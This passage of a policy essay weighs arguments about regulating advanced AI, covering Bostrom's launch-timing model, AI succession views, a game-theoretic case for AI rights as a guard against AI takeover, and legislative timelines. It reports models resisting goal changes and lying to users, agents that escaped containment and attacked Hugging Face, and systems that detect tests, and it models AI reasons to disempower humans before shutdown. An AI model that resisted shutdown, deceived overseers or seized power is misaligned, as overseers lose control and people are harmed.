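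They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades because new methods take a long time to change how people live. In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates invention, which produces methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns them into products such as AI code editors, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and adapt to them. Diffusion is slow, especially where mistakes can kill. A hospital has to test a diagnostic tool, train its staff, settle who is liable and satisfy regulators, and a better model shortens little of that work. Exam results are also poor evidence of usefulness, since a model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Danish lawmakers can mostly adapt existing rules if AI is normal but may need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional.

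Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system can affect only what it can reach, so a company can control a very capable system by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. This gives much of the control to whoever uses the system and does not require solving alignment first. They expect more human jobs to consist of instructing and supervising AI as it takes over more tasks.

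They therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can build or hold powerful models, for instance through licensing or controls on open weights. They consider it brittle, because models get cheaper to make and a single leak can defeat it, and they fear it would concentrate power in a few companies. Resilience means making society harder to damage no matter who has the models, for example by fixing software flaws faster, reporting incidents, and giving defenders good AI tools.

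Yann LeCun also thinks fears of a takeover are overblown, but for other reasons. He has long argued that language models understand too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence by growing larger. In a 2019 Scientific American essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence. Humans inherited it from animals that competed for survival and status, a history machines don't share.

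An AI system could still resist people without any urge to dominate them. A system that pursues almost any goal will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, cites tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. According to Prospect, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the New York Times that models lie to users although nobody trained or told them to. These cases weaken the argument that a machine would need an evolved instinct to work against people, though they do not show that a model could take power.

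In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) treats whether AI is a normal technology as the fundamental question. A reply from the same year, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the Princeton essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains the essay's popularity, it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

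The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, though it supports both sides. Stronger security of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have contained OpenAI's agents. But Hugging Face was attacked even though it had not adopted those agents. Slow diffusion can keep a hospital from relying on a bad product, but it cannot protect the hospital from someone else's agents. It also doesn't stop an AI company from using a new model for research on the day it finishes training, so any recursive self-improvement there would not have to wait for customers or regulators.

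In a joint text of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that strong artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for a secret, self-accelerating burst of AI research. Their remaining dispute is therefore largely about timing. Resilience would help in either case, so someone unsure who is right has good reason to support it. Whether to add restrictions depends on how likely the faster forecast seems and how much harm the restrictions would do if it were wrong.

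### What a delay would cost

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that waiting is dangerous too. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether, and when, to have a risky operation, and rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

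His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% would die each year, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. The highest acceptable risk falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life.

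Bostrom then asks how long people should wait while researchers make the system safer. The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). People die at a rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

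or zero if the result is negative. For some sample values, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

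Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly, but still enough to justify the wait. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, so a short delay is enough, while very slow research reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%, which is equivalent to about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

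The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, but the actual 62 million deaths a year are only about 0.8% of the world's population. Real death rates rise with age, so people can have 40 years left on average even though few of them die this year. At the real rate, an initial risk of 10% that fell by 10% a year would justify waiting about four years, but the table shows no delay for that case.

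Bostrom also finds that the best launch date moves later if people care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble the years they already expect. It moves earlier if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off also favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

Based on his more detailed model, he suggests pausing once a system is ready to launch, usually for a few months to a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks and months of that period, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to speed up development before that point. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, developers should launch sooner after good results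 and keep working after bad ones.

Such a pause is useful only if the developer can contain the finished system while researchers study it, and a superintelligence would be much harder to contain than the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July. Good test results would also be less informative if the system could recognise when it was being tested. These problems favour pausing earlier, while the systems are weaker, even if researchers learn less from each month of the pause.

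Bostrom's calculation includes only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and someone who gives weight to those generations would accept much less risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the danger from AI against other dangers to humanity as a whole. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational to take a risk of a few per cent, and noted that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more risk. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors would have to be considered.

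In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that people also want happy lives for their children and a world they can understand. The reply was that people also care about their parents, which is a reason to hurry. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain than most people from an early launch of superintelligence, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

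A count of life-years also leaves out who is in control. If AI ruled the world and kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years, the launch would count as a success in Bostrom's model. He notes that on his assumptions the acceptable chance of a *misaligned* superintelligence might be as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. His paper is therefore mainly about the risk of death, and people who object to displacement itself could accept his calculations and still want a ban.

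### Surveillance and concentrated power

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A premature pause might discredit later ones. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes if the law exempted national security. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. Enforcement might require "a strong control apparatus" that pushed the world towards totalitarian rule.

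Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023) that control by a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. Many countries would refuse to take part, he argues, and an authority powerful enough to police them would itself be dangerous. He prefers continuous communication and coordination among governments, developers and professional bodies.

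The amount of surveillance a ban needs depends on what it prohibits. Few private individuals own enough hardware to fall under the chip rules in MIRI's draft treaty, so inspectors could leave nearly everyone's computers alone. The treaty's ban on research is more intrusive, because enforcing it depends on interviews and whistleblowers. Authoritarian governments could use the same powers against people who had nothing to do with superintelligence.

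Governments would also need more surveillance over time, because better algorithms would force them to monitor smaller clusters. Bostrom warns that a pause might last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, by which point nobody could govern it. The surveillance objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a halt of a few years.

Of the pauses he discusses, Bostrom finds one in which the leading company uses its head start for extra safety work relatively attractive. It needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he puts the company's lead at only a few months. An international ban that included military work could avoid driving development into secret defence projects. But it might become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere. Closing gaps in a treaty would therefore make cheating harder, but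 would also make the treaty harder to end if it turned out to be a mistake.

Supporters of restriction reply that an unrestricted race could also concentrate power, because the first company or government to control a superintelligence might be able to overrule everyone else without any surveillance treaty. LeCun's fear of centralised control is therefore a reason both to limit a licensing authority's power and to stop one developer from getting too far ahead. People have overthrown many governments, but displacement is by definition practically irreversible. This difference favours restriction, unless AI made a surveillance state just as permanent.

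### AI as a successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to displace humans and did not think this was a tragedy. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described future robots as the offspring of human minds. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that humans should give these robots every advantage and step aside once humans could no longer contribute, as parents do for their children. He thought robot industries could support humans in a comfortable retirement. He also expected some people to transfer their minds into machines, which might blur the line between humans and their successors.

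Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defended the succession from humans to AI in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects researchers to discover how intelligence works and exceed the human level, after which the most intelligent beings will gain power. He considers this inevitable, partly because nobody governs humanity as a whole. Sutton sees AI as a new stage in the history of the universe, in which intelligent beings design their successors instead of just reproducing. He thinks people can choose to see AI as their offspring and be proud, or as alien and be horrified.

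Succession would not be good merely because it was inevitable. People want medicine even though everyone dies eventually, and a later or gentler succession could be much better than an early and violent one. The comparison of AI to children is also weak, because children have human needs and feelings and usually inherit the world because their parents grow old. An AI successor might take over while billions of people were young and wanted to keep running their own lives. Unless alignment is solved, developers also cannot ensure that it would value anything they cared about.

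Moravec and Sutton might answer that people should not favor humans merely for being human. If an AI system had a richer inner life than a person, its interests might deserve as much weight as the person's. But nobody knows whether AI systems can have an inner life. Salib and Goldstein list theories that base consciousness on the flow of information in a mind, on quantum effects in living brains, or on a body's relation to the world. If one of the more demanding theories is true, humans might hand control of the world to machines that feel nothing.

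A machine with a rich inner life would deserve good treatment, but that would not necessarily entitle it to rule. A few developers who created a successor to humanity would also be deciding for eight billion people who had not agreed. Democratic consent would answer part of this objection, though a majority could still vote to give up the future of people who wanted to keep it.

Someone who favours succession could still support strict law on AI development, because it matters which successor humans create and they can choose only once. If the successor's civilisation could last millions of years, a century spent making sure that it was conscious and kind would be a very small loss. This argument is much stronger for Moravec and Sutton than for Bostrom, whose calculation counts only the lives of people now alive. The main reply is that a century's delay might turn into a permanent ban.

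### The conflict between humans and AI under present law

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, accept that AI could take power by force. They think present law makes this more likely. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer may delete it, retrain it or give its chips to a replacement. The police and courts would support the developer if the system resisted. A system whose goals partly differ from its developer's therefore has a reason to disempower humans before they shut it down.

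In one model, this is a game between "humans" and "AIs", each treated as a single player. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, and ignoring means leaving it alone. Higher numbers are better for the player.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

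Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans ignore them. The same reasoning applies to humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring one another. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that it is better to attack than to be attacked, and that mutual attacks destroy more than a one-sided attack. They acknowledge that other versions of the game are possible. For example, if each side preferred peace as long as the other kept it, attacking would no longer always be the best choice.

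Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help in the original game, because they already expect humans to delete them. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans exploit the AIs but treat them well enough that obeying gives the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs would then rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit them than settle for 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this solution would no longer work. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AIs from attacking. That would leave humans with less than 2,999, so they would do better by ignoring the AIs. Humans might also withdraw the right once it became expensive.

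### How rights are meant to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, but Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood. With contract rights, an AI system could promise a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from people who might otherwise threaten or destroy it to get a better bargain.

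Without enforceable contracts, a buyer and a seller face a prisoner's dilemma. If both keep their promises, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so neither trusts the other and each ends up with 1. When a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their promises.

Salib and Goldstein rely on many small trades between humans and AIs to keep the peace, each of which an ordinary court can enforce. A contract not to start a war would not work, because the winner could destroy the courts. An attack is worth at most 5,000 and ends all trade, whereas each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. As long as trade can continue indefinitely, both sides have a reason not to attack.

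This result holds only if the players are fairly patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that it would generally only raise the number of trades required. But if a player values each trade at a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would do better by attacking immediately. A fear that humans would soon withdraw its rights would have the same effect. Thousands of trades a day would make peace much easier to sustain.

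The model also keeps the reward for an attack at 5,000 however rich both sides become, but trade would create more wealth for an attacker to seize. An AI might trade peacefully for 20 years, then attack when it had more to gain and a better chance of winning. For peace to last, the value of future trade has to stay above the value of an attack at every point, which is a stronger requirement than peaceful trade coming out ahead after 1,667 exchanges.

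Both sides also have to trust each other, because an attack is still the best response to an attack. If peaceful trade were worth 5,500 to the AIs in total, they would do better to attack if they thought the chance of a human attack was above one in three. If trade were worth 15,000, they would do better to attack only if they thought that chance was above 91%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help build trust by showing that humans intended to cooperate.

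Evidence from human conflicts supports the claim that trade can reduce conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence in recent times, and Israelis who were given stocks to trade in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. This is weaker evidence about AI, because humans on both sides of a conflict have similar abilities, cannot copy themselves and need many of the same things.

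### If AI is much stronger than humans

War can be a bad choice even for a side that expects to win it. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between humans and AIs destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what remains, so each expects to get 40%. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they would expect 72% and humans 8%. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but the AIs would demand at least 72%.

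Such a peace would save many human lives but might not keep humans dominant. AI systems that owned most of the world's resources might decide what happened to people without breaking any contracts. And if they became almost certain to win a war that destroyed almost nothing, there would be little left to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not help against a system that could defeat humanity at trivial cost ("We are dead either way"), but they expect most systems in the near and medium term to have roughly human-level abilities.

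Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. AI could want human labour even if it were better at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. Doing the work herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. An AI that wanted to use all its chips to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its servers.

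Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with humans only if they do not use up the resource it needs most. People do not need specialised AI chips to live, so an AI that was short of chips might gain by hiring people. If it were short of energy, feeding and housing people would use energy it wanted for its own goals. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after people invented lorries, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their feed.

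The rights proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* work best for AI systems that are strong enough to threaten humans but still have something to lose in a war and something to gain from trade. An earlier draft of the paper said that law should ideally delay powerful AI agents until developers could make them reliably safe. It proposed rights because such a prohibition seemed unlikely to work globally.

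They would also deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves or have comprehensive privacy, since a sudden gain in power could destroy the reasons for peace. To enforce this, a government would need to know how AI systems were using their chips and be able to stop them from building stronger successors. It would also need these powers to enforce a ban or a speed limit.

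## Whether laws can be passed and take effect in time

Few governments have such powers over AI development today, and creating them takes time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily steer a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, and leaded petrol is an example. By the time scientists had shown that it damaged children's brains, refiners and carmakers had relied on it for decades, and most countries took many more years to phase it out.

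They did eventually get rid of it, but doing so was expensive. If AI displaced humans, there would be no late and expensive remedy. A law to prevent displacement therefore has to take effect while the danger is still partly theoretical, when legislators are most likely to regulate the wrong thing.

Amodei cited the dilemma in June 2026 to explain why Anthropic had until then asked for little more than disclosure. By then, he was more worried that AI was advancing faster than governments could respond. In four years, models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can need several years to pass one law. He feared that governments' first measures were already at least a year behind. He also granted that slow lawmaking is often wise, because governments can do great damage when they rush.

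A law on AI development has to take effect before anyone builds a system that could take control, but it doesn't have to change as fast as the technology. A speed limit from 1965 still applies to a car built in 2026, and a ban on fully automated AI research would still apply after a company released a better model.

### How long AI laws have taken

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, five years and three months later. About half of that time came after the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the text in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, developers' duties began a year later, and the Commission could fine them a year after that.

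Laws can also be delayed after they pass. The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline, postponed them to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties have little to do with AI displacing humans, but rules meant to prevent that could be postponed in the same way.

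The EU's slowness had one advantage. The Commission's original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the EU had adopted the proposal unchanged within a year, its AI law would not have covered frontier models.

California took almost two years to pass a law on AI development and put it into effect. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Gizmodo reported that many people saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. In November 2026 he published recommendations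 that would require developers to be able to shut models down, as SB 1047 would have. Even if the legislature adopts them in 2027, the veto will have delayed that requirement by at least two years.

Other states have set long delays between passing a law and applying it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it does not apply until January 2027. Illinois will not require annual independent audits until 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*.

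Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan joined him after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Their draft of June 2026 would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte, who leads his party's work on AI, called the process "frustratingly slow".

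Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in July 2027, which would be quick by these standards, those rules would not start until January 2029.

### How far AI could advance in the meantime

These delays can be compared with the pace of AI progress, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures by the length of the tasks models can complete. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model try the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested three years later, it was at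 least 16 hours.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Several estimates published in 2026 put the recent doubling time at about four months. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows in *t* months by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*):

| Delay | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
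| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| Two years | 64 times | 11 times |

If models can complete 16-hour projects half the time at the start of an 18-month wait, by the end they would complete nine-week projects half the time on the faster trend, and projects of a little over two weeks on the slower one. A rule written for the first kind of model might be quite unsuitable for the second, and legislators can't know in advance which they will get.

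METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. A model that solves nearly all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. This measure therefore can't show whether the trend continued through the second half of 2026. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. A model with a nine-week horizon would succeed only half the time on nine-week tasks of this kind, so it could not necessarily replace a researcher for nine weeks.

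Automated AI research matters more for the timing of a law than any particular time horizon, because it could speed up everything that follows. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a late-2026 episode of an 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that AI might be able to do essentially all the work of building its successors by summer 2027, and that progress might then run at two to 20 times its present speed. He concluded that any limit on the process had to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. Summer 2027 is the early end of a range, since he said only that full automation might become possible by then. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), but a company's target is weak evidence of when it will succeed.

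Other forecasts leave more time. Scher and colleagues cite experts who expect AI research to be automated between 2028 and 2033, and the largest group in the Cybernews poll expected recursive self-improvement in three to 25 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. The report's definition requires AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI research could be automated much earlier.

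A SAFE AI Act that started in January 2029 would be about 18 months too late on Wiblin's forecast and would start ten months after OpenAI's target. If automation comes in 2033, Congress would have four years to see how the rules worked and correct them. Uncertainty about which forecast is right is a reason to prefer the earlier law, since Congress can amend rules that come too soon but not rules that come after displacement. But early laws also face Collingridge's dilemma, and one that restricts the wrong thing might satisfy the public for years while the real danger grew.

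### The votes in Congress

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Lau and colleagues reported majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The House majority is easily enough to pass a bill. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills by prolonging debate (a filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end it, so the Democrats would need four Republicans to vote with them.

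Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get those votes. Some Republican senators, such as Josh Hawley, have pressed for action. John Thune, who leads the Senate Republicans, and Ted Cruz are working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Semafor, Cruz said the bill is about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A law limited to those threats could win support from both parties without addressing the risk that humans lose control of AI.

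President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them, about one in six of the party's House members and a quarter of its senators. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could win that many Republican votes at today's level of concern, and thinks a bill weak enough to win them might not be much use.

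Trump's term ends in January 2029. If Congress waited for a successor who would sign the SAFE AI Act, most of its rules could not apply before the middle of 2030.

Congress can get around a veto to some extent. Presidents find it hard to reject the annual defence bill or the bills that fund the government, so legislators often attach other measures to them. In late 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the defence bill. Wiblin would fund CAISI the same way, and thinks there may be supermajorities for protecting whistleblowers and for requiring companies to report incidents and keep a working off switch. The new committee chairs can also make company staff testify under oath about how much compute their companies use and which test results they did not publish. Wiblin thinks these measures would help, but would not give companies the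 extra time he believes they need to test and align models of about human ability.

Democrats also disagree among themselves about procedure. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Without such a committee, a broad bill may again have to pass through several committees or be broken up.

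### Public opinion and campaign money

Polls show wide support for regulation, though they measure different things:

- In an exit poll reported by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.
- In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
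- An Annenberg survey from earlier in the year, cited by Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This included 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.
- Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, including almost 80% of Republicans.

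The exit poll is the weakest evidence of support for limits on frontier AI, because it combined AI with data centres. Many people oppose data centres because of electricity prices or local land use, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. People can also think AI is developing too fast because of job losses or fake videos. None of these questions asked people to choose between a licensing law and a ban. Wiblin, who wants strong regulation, ranks AI only about fourth or fifth among the reasons for the backlash against Republicans.

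The Annenberg result may matter most if Trump vetoes a bill. If just over half of Republican voters think the government has done too little, a Republican legislator could vote against him on this issue without obviously defying the party's supporters. But legislators also worry about primary elections, where a president's endorsement can matter more than a general poll.

The industry has spent heavily on both sides. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter rules. The election result suggests that the first group's money was not enough to elect the Congress it wanted. Companies may have more influence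 over the details of a bill, which fewer voters follow. A lobbyist who can't stop a bill may still be able to lengthen the delay before it takes effect from six months to 18. On the faster trend in the table above, the time horizon would grow eightfold in that extra year.

### Preemption and the states

States can pass AI laws while Congress debates, unless federal law stops them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt to block state laws, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then tried without Congress, ordering the Commerce Department in December 2025 to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. That effort had stalled in the courts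 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Its own transparency and audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If it had become law in early 2027, states could not have tightened their rules on development until 2030, when most of the period that worries Wiblin would be over. Preemption takes effect on the date set in the law, whereas the federal rules that replace state law need an agency, staff and standards before they have any effect. Supporters of preemption are, however, reasonably concerned about 50 conflicting sets of rules.

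California may now be able to act faster than Washington. On 18 November Governor Newsom proposed letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature returns on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to carry the plan through, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house.

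An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, but an urgency statute, which needs two-thirds of each house, takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. The Democrats' majority is large enough to pass one, so if they stayed united, they could have limits in force by spring 2027, within Wiblin's three to six months. Wiblin says the companies couldn't move all their researchers out of the state in a few months to avoid the rules. He considers a court challenge the main danger. A judge could suspend the law while the case continued, and a year's delay would be a victory for the companies even if California eventually won.

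### Company promises as a stopgap

Companies can change their own conduct much faster than a legislature can pass a law. Anthropic began its 14-day waiting period without needing anyone's permission. Voluntary promises, if kept, could therefore protect people until binding rules were ready.

Some AI companies have weakened their voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system. Both changes weaken the commitments in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks.

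Supporters of binding laws cite this as a reason to pass them. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany makes three further objections to the industry's "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises a particular safeguard once a model reaches a particular capability. Skladany argues that the commitments do not cover every company, carry no penalties, and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough.

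Anthropic's experience also shows why a company might want to be able to revise its rules. Amodei wrote that a fixed list of safety requirements for future models is very likely to go wrong, because requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A company can correct such a list in weeks, but a legislature may need years. This is a reason to give an agency the power to update technical rules, but it does not explain why a company should also be free to drop the promise to stop.

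### Emergency laws

Legislatures can act quickly after a shock. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2008 Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system 18 days after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons 26 days after a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch in 2019.

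In all three cases, the head of government wanted the law. Officials also had earlier work to build on; the Justice Department, for example, had asked for some of the Patriot Act's powers years before. Existing agencies could start using the money or powers immediately. An emergency AI law in 2027 might have draft bills to build on, but it would face a president hostile to it and depend on a small testing body in the Commerce Department.

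The attack on Hugging Face was a smaller shock, and more than four months later Congress had passed no law in response. But the attack did change the debate. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Amodei's proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. By early December, Congress had three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

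Wiblin guesses that overcoming Trump's opposition will take another event at least as shocking. It might be an AI system that visibly seeks power over a long period, a cyberattack that disables essential services, or even a pandemic caused by AI. He thinks politicians' willingness to act might then rise tenfold or a hundredfold, and he wants specialists to draft good legislation before that happens. Afterwards, most legislators would know little about AI, and an angry public might want to punish the companies as much as to reduce the risk. He expects people to unite behind a simple demand to ban superintelligence. A ban passed in the weeks after such an event would need a workable definition of superintelligence, which neither the American nor the British bill yet provides.

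Governments can sometimes act without a new law. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) describe in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Anthropic stopped access on 12 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

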